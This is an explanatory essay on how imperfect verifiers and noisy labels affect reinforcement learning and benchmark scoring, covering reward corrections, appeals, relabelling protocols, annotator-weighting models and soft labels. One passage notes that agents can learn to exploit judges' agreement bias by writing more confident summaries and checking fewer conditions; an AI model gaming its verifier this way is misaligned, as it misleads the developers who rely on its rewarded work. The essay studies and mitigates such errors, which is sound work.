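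Systematic rejections of correct answers are often less harmful, since an agent can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. If a verification program rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", the agent can learn to write fractions. It does more harm when a verifier rejects a valid but unusual method, because the agent then learns not to use that method.

### Correcting rewards and hearing appeals

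Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Gupta and Joshi report that programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer, but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Tests for computer programs tend instead to accept faulty programs. But when language models wrote tests for repaired software, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference repair. The developers of TinyV, a small model that checks answers, examined 226,000 responses that a program had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct.

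In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to correct rewards for such errors. The *backward correction* applies the flip-rate formula to each reward. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so rewards average 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. It gives an accepted attempt a weight of $\rho_1$ and a rejected one a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. These weights average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct attempt and −0.7 for a wrong one, so the agent learns by moving away from wrong attempts.

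To estimate the false negative rate, the researchers let rejected answers be appealed during training:

1. A program compares each answer with the reference.
2. TinyV re-examines a random 10% of the rejected answers.
3. Dividing the number of overturned rejections by 0.1 gives an estimate of all the correct answers that the program rejected.
4. The estimated false negative rate is this number divided by the sum of this number and the accepted answers. A running average smooths it from one update to the next.

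Suppose the program accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. TinyV re-examines 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 15. Scaled up to all 600, that gives an estimated 150 wrongly rejected answers and a false negative rate of 150/550, or about 27%.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training with different rewards. "Appeals" means overturned answers earn a reward, and the last column adds the forward correction.

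| Model | Before training | Program only | Model judge only | Appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Training with appeals and the correction gave the best result for all four models, 1.4 to 2.4 points above training with the program alone. Appeals without the correction gave worse results than the program alone for three of the four, perhaps because TinyV also overturned some rejections of wrong answers. Training with the model judge alone gave worse results than the program for all four, and left Llama worse than before training.

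Appeals are riskier on hard questions, where nearly all rejected answers are wrong. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the program accepts 40 of them and nothing else. If a second verifier rechecked the 960 rejected answers, recognised the ten correct ones and wrongly accepted 5% of the rest, it would overturn nearly 60 rejections, more than four fifths of them mistakenly. The estimated false negative rate would also be far too high.

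It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting for errors, because the corrected runs also calculate advantages differently from the ordinary GRPO runs they are compared with. Cai and colleagues show that GRPO's usual calculation cancels the correction, since scaling or shifting all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages essentially unchanged. They therefore use the corrected values directly, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and in the forward correction they also don't subtract the group's average. These changes could affect the results even if every verdict were correct.

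The corrections also helped when the errors depended on the format of the answer. In one test, the false positive rate was 0.2, while the false negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training with uncorrected rewards, but rose to 31.9% with the forward correction. Uncorrected errors can also damage unrelated skills. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected rewards, but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

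These losses are much larger than those Fu and colleagues measured. The error rates were higher, but the training settings also differed, and settings can matter a great deal. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, restoring a standard limit on the size of each update improved the results of noisy training by about six points.

### From mathematics to long agent tasks

These studies mostly train models with no more than 8 billion parameters to give a single answer to a mathematics problem. Fu and colleagues list long interactive tasks and agents that use tools among the cases they have not tested. The basic calculation applies to any attempt that a verifier accepts or rejects, but long tasks differ in several ways that probably make verifier errors more harmful.

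Models that judge agent trajectories often have an agreement bias, so their errors are mostly acceptances of failed trajectories. An agent can learn to exploit this by writing more confident summaries and checking fewer conditions. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their correction leaves a bias when the verifier's errors depend on such features, and they recommend making the verifier more robust in that case. Appeals would also have to cover accepted trajectories, with a second verifier re-examining a sample of them.

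Two verifiers with the same $J$ can therefore have very different effects on the agents trained with them. From the rates given earlier, $J$ is 0.67 for the Universal Verifier, which errs almost only by rejecting, and 0.64 for GPT-5 as an ordinary judge of web and desktop tasks, which errs more by accepting. The Universal Verifier is probably the safer choice because false positives do more harm and an agent can learn to produce them, although these rates come from different tasks.

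Long attempts are also more expensive, so developers run fewer of them and random errors have less chance to cancel out. GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole attempt, so one mistaken acceptance of Lindqvar rewards all twenty steps, including the misread obituary. Correct steps also earn rewards in other attempts, which should help separate them from the mistake. But if the verifier misses the same mistake every time, the misreading earns as much reward as the careful steps before it.

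## Finding and correcting doubtful labels

Checking every label again would take about as much work as relabelling the data. Developers therefore look for the labels most likely to be wrong, usually those that a capable verifier disagrees with. Zhai and colleagues similarly treated failures by several strong models as a sign that a label might be wrong when they re-examined Humanity's Last Exam.

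### From a doubt to a revised label

Suppose an annotator has marked "Tove Lindqvar" as a correct answer to the novelist question. Correcting that label takes five steps:

1. Flag the item. A verifier judges every labelled trajectory, and a program lists those on which the verdict and the label differ.
2. Gather evidence. The verifier quotes the obituary, which says that Lindqvar died abroad. The record should also contain whatever the annotator relied on.
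3. Adjudicate, which means settling the dispute on the evidence. Somebody compares the two cases, then keeps the label, changes it or marks the item as ambiguous.
4. Record the reason. The dataset stores the deciding passage with the label, so that other people can check the decision or reverse it.
5. Re-score. Every verifier tested on the dataset gets a new score, including those that had no part in the dispute.

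Many datasets don't record the reasons for their labels. Huang and colleagues found disputes over two older fact-checking datasets hard to settle conclusively because the labels came without explanations.

### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Seo and colleagues applied this kind of procedure to 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, where each label records whether an accompanying document supports the statement. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every statement, and at least one of them contradicted the label on about 40%. GPT-4o mini then read the models' explanations under three sets of instructions, checking whether an explanation covered every part of the statement, whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, and whether each step was sound. 344 statements passed all three checks.

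People reviewed those 344 and found the 117 mislabelled statements (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) mentioned earlier. The model was wrong on the other 68. About four out of five flagged statements were thus mislabelled or ambiguous. At the reported four minutes per statement, one annotator needs about 23 hours to read the flagged statements and would need 117 hours to read the whole set.

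The team corrected the 117 labels and moved the 159 ambiguous statements into a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 statements form ClearFacts. The most common problem in GrayFacts, at 38%, was that the document gave incomplete or indirect information. Vague or ambiguous wording accounted for 30%, outside knowledge for 20% and numerical precision for 10%. One item depends on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club.

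The table shows how the changes affected five verifiers. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, out of 100, and the rankings cover nine verifiers.

| Verifier | Before the changes | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
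| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, the small trained verifier, outranked three larger models on the original labels but fell below all of them after the labels were corrected. A developer who used the original labels to choose a verifier could have picked the wrong one.

The GrayFacts scores are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because the source datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases. The selection procedure also explains much of why the scores are so low. A statement could enter GrayFacts only if a model had contradicted its label, and verifiers similar to the four flagging models will usually contradict that label too.

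The same selection may exaggerate MiniCheck's fall. Every correction changed a label to the verdict of one of the flagging models, which favours verifiers that resemble them. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same developer as o3-mini, and R1-Llama belongs to the same family as Llama 3.1. If MiniCheck disputed a wrong label that all four accepted, nobody reviewed the label and MiniCheck still lost the point. People confirmed the corrections, so the new labels are probably better than the old, but the exact ranking is less certain.

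Nobody inspected the 1,405 statements that the models did not flag. In about 1,050 of these, all four models agreed with the label. In the other 350 or so, a model disagreed with it, but the model's explanation failed one of the checks. Based on preliminary experiments, Seo and colleagues expect few errors among them, and they describe their percentages as minimums. The percentages also don't describe the source datasets as a whole, because the team had already removed statements it considered unverifiable.

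### Audit-then-Score

Seo and colleagues cleaned their data once. Huang and colleagues propose to keep correcting a benchmark each time a better verifier appears, under a protocol called *Audit-then-Score*. Their benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, contains claims from AI-written research reports. It stores a label and a written reason for each claim, and both can change:

1. A new verifier, the *challenger*, judges every claim in the current version.
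2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An *auditor*, who may be an expert or another model, compares the challenger's case with the stored reason and accepts the change only if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
5. Only then does the challenger receive a score, measured against the new version.

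When a label is wrong and the challenger is right, the challenger would lose a point under the usual method, but here it gains the point if it can persuade the auditor. The auditor also has an easier job than the original annotator. Amazon Science's own account of the work, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, explains that an expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

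To test the protocol, the researchers had experts label 621 claims alone and then audit three increasingly strong challengers. They hid the 143 claims with known answers among the 621. The first challenger, SmolAgents, is a general-purpose search agent. The other two were versions of the team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries.

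| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims labelled correctly (of 143) | Claims needing expert work (of 621) | Share of all expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 (60.8%) | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 115 (80.4%) | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 122 (85.3%) | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 130 (90.9%) | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labelling. They covered fewer claims each time, and the published shares imply that an audited claim took a little over half as long as an original label in round 1 and less than a third as long in rounds 2 and 3. By then the experts knew the reports well, so auditors new to the material would probably be slower.

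The largest improvement came in round 1, the review described earlier. The agent led experts to fix 32 labels (22.4% of the hidden claims) and misled them on four (2.8%).

Some of the improvement may come from reading the claims again. The study had no comparison group of experts who reconsidered their labels without an agent's arguments, so it can't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of the arguments. The experts would also have scored better by becoming stricter, since most of the hidden claims contain planted errors, but that can't explain the whole rise. Rejecting all 143 claims would give 120 correct labels, and the final version had 130, so at least ten of the 23 supported claims must have been labelled correctly.

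### Auditing only some of the disputes

A developer may not be able to afford to audit every dispute. Huang and colleagues replayed their experiment as if experts had audited only a random share of the disputes in each round and left the other labels unchanged. The table shows the accuracy on the hidden claims.

| Share of disputes audited | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
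| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three quarters of the disputes gives nearly the same final accuracy as auditing all of them (a difference of two claims), probably because the next challenger can dispute a wrong label that escaped an earlier audit. Partial auditing therefore mostly delays corrections. The delay matters more if the developer plans only one round, where auditing half of the disputes captures less than 60% of the improvement.

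The researchers also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if a human auditor and a model auditor both accepted the challenge. Accuracy rose from about 86% to 88% in round 2 but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3. These differences amount to a few claims at most, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stricter rule is better.

### Errors that nobody disputes

The main weakness of these methods is that they only examine labels that a verifier disputes. If the label and the verifier are both wrong, they agree, so nobody checks the label. This is probably why experts corrected none of the 16 hidden claims that they and the first agent had both got wrong.

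A later challenger can still catch such errors. After round 1, 28 hidden claims had wrong labels, including those 16. By round 3 only 13 wrong labels remained, so at least 15 of the 28 had been corrected, including at least three of the 16 shared mistakes. Huang and colleagues conclude from a separate test with model auditors that auditors can only choose among evidence already collected, so further progress depends on verifiers that find new evidence.

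Shared errors also distort the verifier's score. For example, suppose 150 of a dataset's 1,000 labels are wrong, and a verifier flags 200 of the 1,000 as doubtful.

| | Verifier agrees with the label | Verifier disputes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 740 | 110 |
| Label is wrong | 60 | 90 |

An auditor settles all 200 disputes correctly and changes 90 labels. This reduces the number of wrong labels from 150 to 60, but the verifier agrees with all 60. Its score rises from 80% to 89%, although it is right on only 740 + 90 = 830 items, or 83%.

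A different verifier that is also right on 83% of items, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, would be right on about 50 of the 60 items that are still mislabelled. It would be marked wrong on those 50 and marked right on the other ten, where its mistakes match the wrong labels, so it would score 79%. The verifier that triggered the corrections scores ten percentage points higher, even though the two are equally accurate.

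The auditor can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the 800 agreed items. In a sample of 400, the auditor would expect to find about 30 wrong labels, or 7.5%. That rate would suggest that about 60 of the 800 are wrong and that the verifier's true accuracy is about six points below its score. The auditor can correct the 30 labels and decide whether the remaining items are worth reading. A sample of 100 would take less time to review but give a much less precise estimate, since the measured error rate could easily fall between 3% and 12%.

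Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. They can retest only the patients on whom the two tests disagree, which is called discrepancy analysis, but the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used such retests cautiously. A third test matched the new test on 55 of the 86 results where the new and established tests disagreed, but the researchers did not reclassify any result, partly because they had run the third test only on the disagreements.

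Huang and colleagues were less cautious when they tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. The verifier's verdicts differed from 29 of the 188 labels, and the team re-examined only those. In 12 cases, the evidence stored with the claim did not support its label. For example, SciFact labeled as true a claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but that finding did not cover other variants. After the review, the verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. The review could not have lowered the estimate, because the team counted the other 159 verdicts as correct without checking them.

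### Checking the agreed cases too

*LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,000 questions about long videos. Three model judges (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o) mark the answers by majority vote. To test the marking, human experts reviewed about 200 cases where the judges disagreed and another 400 drawn at random from those where they agreed. The random sample covered every type of question and every level of difficulty.

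The researchers repeated this for ten agents, and the experts disagreed with the majority vote in 54 of 6,172 comparisons, or 0.87%. Split cases made up about a third of the comparisons but only about 7% of all answers, so this figure does not estimate the vote's overall error rate.

Yu and colleagues report only the combined figure, but it limits how many errors the agreed cases can contain. About 4,000 of the comparisons came from those cases, so if all 54 differences were among them, the judges would have been wrong on 1.4% of the agreed cases. The overall error rate must therefore be between about 0.2% and 1.3%, depending on how the differences were divided.

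This figure is reassuring about marking answers against a reference, which is a fairly easy task. The judges had the reference answer and a list of the key evidence. The figure gives little evidence of how well judges can assess a long trajectory without those aids, and it doesn't measure whether the reference answers are correct.

A developer who expects errors to cluster can review more of the agreed items that are likely to be wrong. On hard questions, "correct" labels are less reliable than "incorrect" ones, so agreed "correct" labels deserve a larger sample. The developer then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size, or the overall estimate will be too high.

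### Drift towards the challenger

Repeated corrections can also make the labels reflect the challenger's tendencies, because every accepted change makes a label match the challenger's verdict. This does no harm if the challenger is right and the auditor is reliable, but on ambiguous items it can replace one defensible reading with another.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 ambiguous items, half labelled under a strict reading and half under a lenient one. A challenger that always argues for the strict reading disputes the 50 lenient labels, and the auditor accepts 40% of its arguments, which brings the number of strict labels to 70. If a similar challenger then makes the same arguments and the auditor again accepts 40%, another 12 labels change, bringing the total to 82. Each round moves the labels towards the challenger's preference, and this shift is the only reason they look more consistent.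 Marking such items as ambiguous when they are first disputed would prevent this.

Huang and colleagues recognise the risk and plan several safeguards for future versions of their benchmark, which they expect model auditors to maintain for the most part:

- A challenger can trigger an audit only if it does better than the current benchmark on the hidden claims.
- Experts audit the benchmark again once changes have affected more than 5% of its labels.
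- Each version has its own number and a public list of changes, and comparisons over time use a single version.

The hidden claims are poor at detecting a challenger that rejects too many claims, though they would detect one that accepts too many. A challenger that called every claim unsupported would get 84% of them right, which would have been enough to trigger an audit after round 1, when the benchmark itself scored 80.4%. The auditor should reject most of such a challenger's arguments, but a hidden set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims would be a better test.

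The threshold for a new expert audit is also close to the rate at which experts change their own labels. About a month after the last round, experts relabelled the ordinary claims with the agents' verdicts in view and gave the same label as before 92.7% of the time. A new audit could therefore change as many labels through expert inconsistency as had changed through drift.

Version numbers make drift visible, but verifiers that have been challengers still have an advantage. On the current version of the benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scores 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, and both configurations had helped revise the labels. GPT-Researcher, the best verifier that had never been a challenger, scores 69.1%. It could not dispute labels because no competing verifier had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims.

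Part of DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real. Experts re-examined 30 cases from ExpertQA, a dataset DeepFact-Eval did not help label, where its verdict differed from the original label. They saw neither the verdict nor the label, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. A fairer comparison on DeepFact-Bench would collect every verifier's disagreements with the labels before scoring any verifier.

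## Training and scoring with labels that stay ambiguous

Some disputes remain unresolved after adjudication. The web page that would settle the question may have gone offline, or the annotators may agree on every fact but apply different standards. The developer still has to decide what to do with these items.

The answer about the location of NeurIPS 2025 leaves out Mexico City. If three of five annotators mark it correct and two mark it incorrect, the developer has six main options.

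| Option | What the dataset then contains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Correct" | Nobody can see that two annotators disagreed |
| Weighted vote | The verdict with more weight behind it | Somebody has to estimate how reliable each annotator is |
| Soft label | A probability, such as 0.6 | The number does not show why the annotators split |
| Third label | "Undecided" | Annotators may choose it to avoid hard work |
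| Range of accepted answers | Both the short and the full answer count as correct | A generous range lets wrong answers through |
| Removal | Nothing | The dataset loses mostly hard items |

Allowing a range of answers works for questions with several valid ones, such as those the A²SEARCH method found, but it doesn't help when annotators disagree about whether an agent did enough work.

### Weighting annotators by their error rates

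A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and what the true labels are at the same time. For yes-or-no labels, it gives each annotator a true positive rate and a false positive rate. If $\pi$ is the pass rate and $v_j$ is annotator $j$'s verdict, the probability that an answer is correct is

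$$P(\text{correct}\mid v) = \frac{\pi\prod_j P(v_j\mid\text{correct})}{\pi\prod_j P(v_j\mid\text{correct}) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P(v_j\mid\text{incorrect})}$$

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time mark an answer correct, and one who is right 95% of the time marks it incorrect. The probability of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 if the answer is correct and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 if it is incorrect. With even prior odds, the probability that the answer is correct is 0.018/0.170, or about 11%, despite the two-to-one vote in its favor. It would take eight of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. On a hard question with a pass rate of 5%, the same three votes give a probability of only 0.6%.

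The developer usually doesn't know the error rates, so the model estimates them in a loop:

1. Use the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's verdicts with the provisional labels to estimate the two error rates, and estimate the pass rate from the same labels.
3. Calculate a new probability for every item with the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities until they stop changing. An item with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an incorrect one.

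These error rates serve the same purpose as the flip rates used to correct a verifier's training, but the model estimates them from how annotators' verdicts overlap, without any true labels.

### Adding the difficulty of the item

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every item. Whitehill and colleagues (2009) relaxed this with a model called GLAD, which gives each annotator an ability $a$ and each item an easiness $b$ above zero. The probability that the annotator labels the item correctly is

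$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-ab}}$$

As the item gets harder, $b$ approaches zero and even a good annotator's accuracy approaches 50%. Suppose the three annotators above are right 60%, 60% and 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1. On an item with an easiness of 0.2, they are right only 52%, 52% and 64% of the time. The same three votes give a probability of 39% instead of 11%, because the strong annotator's vote now counts for less.

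Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested both models on ratings from language models acting as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models rated news summaries, dialogue responses and translations. Ahn combined their ratings in several ways and measured how closely each resulting ranking matched the human ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Each table cell gives the result on the full dataset, then the average over random sets of 50 items.

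| Method | Summaries (1,600) | Dialogue (360) | Translations (19,725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 / 0.526 | 0.672 / 0.668 | 0.416 / 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 / 0.529 | 0.695 / 0.678 | 0.423 / 0.399 |
| GLAD | 0.545 / 0.543 | 0.685 / 0.680 | 0.419 / 0.405 |
| AGORA | 0.556 / 0.550 | 0.705 / 0.696 | 0.426 / 0.409 |

Dawid–Skene beats the plain average on the full datasets but loses most of its advantage with 50 items. When Ahn repeated the 50-item test with 30 random groups of judges, Dawid–Skene did worse than the average on all three datasets. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 25 probabilities for each judge, and 50 items are too few for that. AGORA, Ahn's own method, needs five numbers per judge. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has two error rates, so the shortage of data should be less severe for the labels discussed here.

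A plain vote can also be good enough when the annotators are about equally reliable. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) takes a plain vote among its eleven models, citing earlier studies in which voting outperformed Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

### When annotators share a blind spot

Both models assume that annotators make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label (and, for GLAD, the difficulty). Suppose four annotators label 100 trajectories. Three of them never open obituaries, so they make the same mistake on 20 trajectories, and the fourth is always right. The majority vote matches the three every time. Dawid–Skene starts from that vote and estimates that the three are always right and the fourth is right only 80% of the time. Further iterations don't change these estimates.

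GLAD fails for another reason. It assumes that an annotator with positive ability has a better than even chance of being right, however hard the item is, so it can't represent an item that fools most good annotators. If all four annotators accept the same wrong answer, GLAD treats their agreement as evidence that the item is easy.

Model judges often share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation $\rho$ between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

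$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $n = 9$ and $\rho = 0.39$, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. A model like GLAD could therefore close only a small part of that gap.

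Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of these items and the majority vote on 72.0%. On two of three other datasets, the methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and on the third, Dawid–Skene was 0.8 points better. Some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity is not the main cause.

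More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 items, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation among six frontier judges almost unchanged on this dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

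Adding five small open models to the six frontier judges doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups make different mistakes. This independence helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the items, against 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone, but on the second dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

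Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of items with trusted labels. They used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among a majority vote, a 75% majority and two rules that discount agreement between judges with similar errors. They ended up with the simple majority vote on each of eight factuality datasets. Trusted labels are still useful because the votes alone can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

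### What a soft label teaches a verifier

A *soft label* is a probability that replaces "correct" or "incorrect" as the training target. Developers can calculate it from the annotators' votes or, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes, ask each annotator for a probability. With a soft label $s$ and an estimate $p$, the penalty used for ordinary labels becomes

$$L = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

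The penalty is lowest when the verifier's estimate $p$ equals the soft label $s$, so any more confident estimate raises it. The strength of the correction to the verifier's raw score is $p - s$. If the verifier estimates 0.9, a soft label of 0.6 pushes the estimate down with a strength of 0.3, while the majority label "correct", which has a value of 1, pushes it up with a strength of 0.1.

Training on all five votes as separate examples has the same average effect as training on their soft label. Training on the majority vote instead makes the verifier overconfident. If every annotator has a 60% chance of accepting a certain kind of trajectory, a panel of five will label about 68% of those trajectories "correct" by majority. A verifier trained on these labels learns to predict 0.68 rather than 0.6, and with larger panels its prediction moves closer to 1.

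The extra information matters only if the developer uses the verifier's probability. A cut-off of 0.5 lets trajectories with estimates of 0.6 and 0.99 into the next training set, while a cut-off of 0.9 excludes the one at 0.6.

A soft label can still be wrong. When two weak annotators outvote one strong annotator, their answer gets a vote share of 0.67, but Dawid–Skene gives it a probability of 0.11. Vote shares also reflect any mistakes the annotators have in common.

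### Doubt about the facts and difference of standards

A soft label of 0.6 can express uncertainty about a fact or disagreement about a standard. Suppose nobody can tell from the obituary which country Lindqvar's hospital is in, and 0.6 is the probability that she died in the country of her birth. There is one true answer, and learning the hospital's address would move the label to 0 or 1. For the NeurIPS answer, 0.6 is the share of annotators whose standard allows it to omit Mexico City, and more facts about the conference will not change that share.

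Both are special cases of one formula. If a share $w_k$ of annotators applies standard $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the answer meets that standard, the soft label is

$$s = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

For Lindqvar, there is one standard with $p = 0.6$. For NeurIPS, there are two standards with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer certainly meets the first and certainly fails the second. A verifier trained only on $s$ can't learn to tell these two cases apart.

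Dawid–Skene handles the second case badly because it assumes each answer has one true label. If most annotators are lenient, the model will infer that the strict ones often reject correct answers and give their rejections less weight. The resulting label can be close to 1 because the lenient standard was more common, and a reader could mistake that for certainty about a fact.

It is better to record the grading standard separately from the label. The developer can then train the verifier on the same NeurIPS trajectory twice, once labeled "correct" with the instruction to judge by the user's main intention, and once labeled "incorrect" with the instruction to require a complete answer. Neither label needs to be soft. The share of annotators who chose each label is then useful only for predicting how a randomly chosen annotator would judge.

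Clearer instructions remove only some differences in annotators' standards. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared seven labelling tasks with detailed guidelines. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items per task and asked about unclear rules. The team answered, revised the guidelines and then collected five independent labels for each of 1,500 items. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was above 0.8 on three tasks, including sorting purchases into types. It was only 0.45 for classifying social texts and 0.39 for judging whether a text about disease raises a privacy concern.

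Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks. Nobody adjudicated the items afterwards, so some of the disagreement is probably due to annotators' oversights, which better rules would not eliminate.

### Evidence on training with soft labels

There is little direct evidence on verifiers, and the closest experiments concern other kinds of judgement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compares models trained to detect sexism in Arabic comments using majority labels, soft labels (annotators' vote shares) or individual annotators' labels. Training on soft or individual labels had more effect on which comments the models and annotators agreed about than on how often they agreed overall. The models trained on soft labels were also only slightly better than a simple word-based model at telling contested comments from unanimous ones (by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale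 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so training on soft labels does not guarantee that a model will recognise contested items.

Annotators are more likely to disagree because their standards differ when they label sexism than when they name the country where a novelist died, so soft labels may work better when the doubt is about facts.

A developer who has no human votes can estimate a soft label by asking a model the same question many times and using the share of "correct" verdicts, or by asking it to state the expected distribution of human labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares the two methods and finds that repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label, while a stated distribution was better at predicting disagreement. The Arabic study found no consistent benefit from asking models for a vote count,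 so neither method is a dependable substitute for several annotators.

### "Undecided" as a label and a verdict

A third label, such as "undecided", keeps an item in the dataset without forcing a choice, but it needs a clear definition. An annotator may choose it because the evidence is missing or because both verdicts are defensible. Further searching can help when evidence is missing, but when both verdicts are defensible, somebody has to set a standard. Using a separate label for each case shows which of these steps an item needs.

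A verifier can also abstain. Suppose the loss is 10 for accepting a wrong trajectory, 2 for rejecting a correct one, and 1 for a human check. If $p$ is the probability that the trajectory is correct, the expected loss is $10(1-p)$ for accepting and $2p$ for rejecting. The verifier should therefore accept when $p$ is above 0.9, reject when it is below 0.5, and send everything in between to a person. This rule assumes that the person can find the answer. On an item where annotators apply different standards, a human check only adds another vote.

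A verifier that may abstain needs a score for both its accuracy on the items it judges and the share of items it judges. For example, a verifier that abstains on 300 of 1,000 trajectories and is right on 665 of the other 700 has an accuracy of 95%. If the 300 are the hard questions, the developer can learn little from that figure about the cases that needed a verifier.

### What removing ambiguous items costs

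Removing ambiguous statements also raises a verifier's score without improving the verifier. Seo and colleagues' changes to their data raised o1's F1 score from 72.7 to 85.4, and we roughly estimate from their figures that removal alone accounts for about half of the rise. The original set had about equal numbers of each label, so we can treat F1 scores as approximate accuracies. On that basis, o1 matched about 1,272 of the 1,749 original labels, but only about 15 of the 159 ambiguous ones. Without the ambiguous statements, it would have matched about 1,257 of 1,590, or 79%.

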